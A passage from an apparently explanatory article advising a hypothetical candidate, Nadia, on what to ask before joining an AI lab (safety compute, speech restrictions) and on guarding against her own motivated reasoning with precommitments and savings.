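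- **How much computing power did the team ask for, and how much did it get?** OpenAI's former safety staff reportedly learned that a public promise was not enough.
- **What may she say publicly, during the job and after it?** Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it. Carlsmith agreed before he started that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work at Anthropic, which needs the company's approval.

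A job candidate should ask former employees the same questions she asks current staff. As 80,000 Hours points out, current staff may be honest, but they work there partly because they believe in the company.

Nadia's own motives are harder to check. In the 2026 interview, Todd noted that it is convenient for applicants to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. He suggested that they have a concrete plan, find friends who will challenge them, and perhaps write down in advance what they will do if certain things happen. Nadia might give a friend outside the industry a signed note saying that she will leave if the lab moves her to capabilities work for more than three months. She would also need enough savings to keep that promise.
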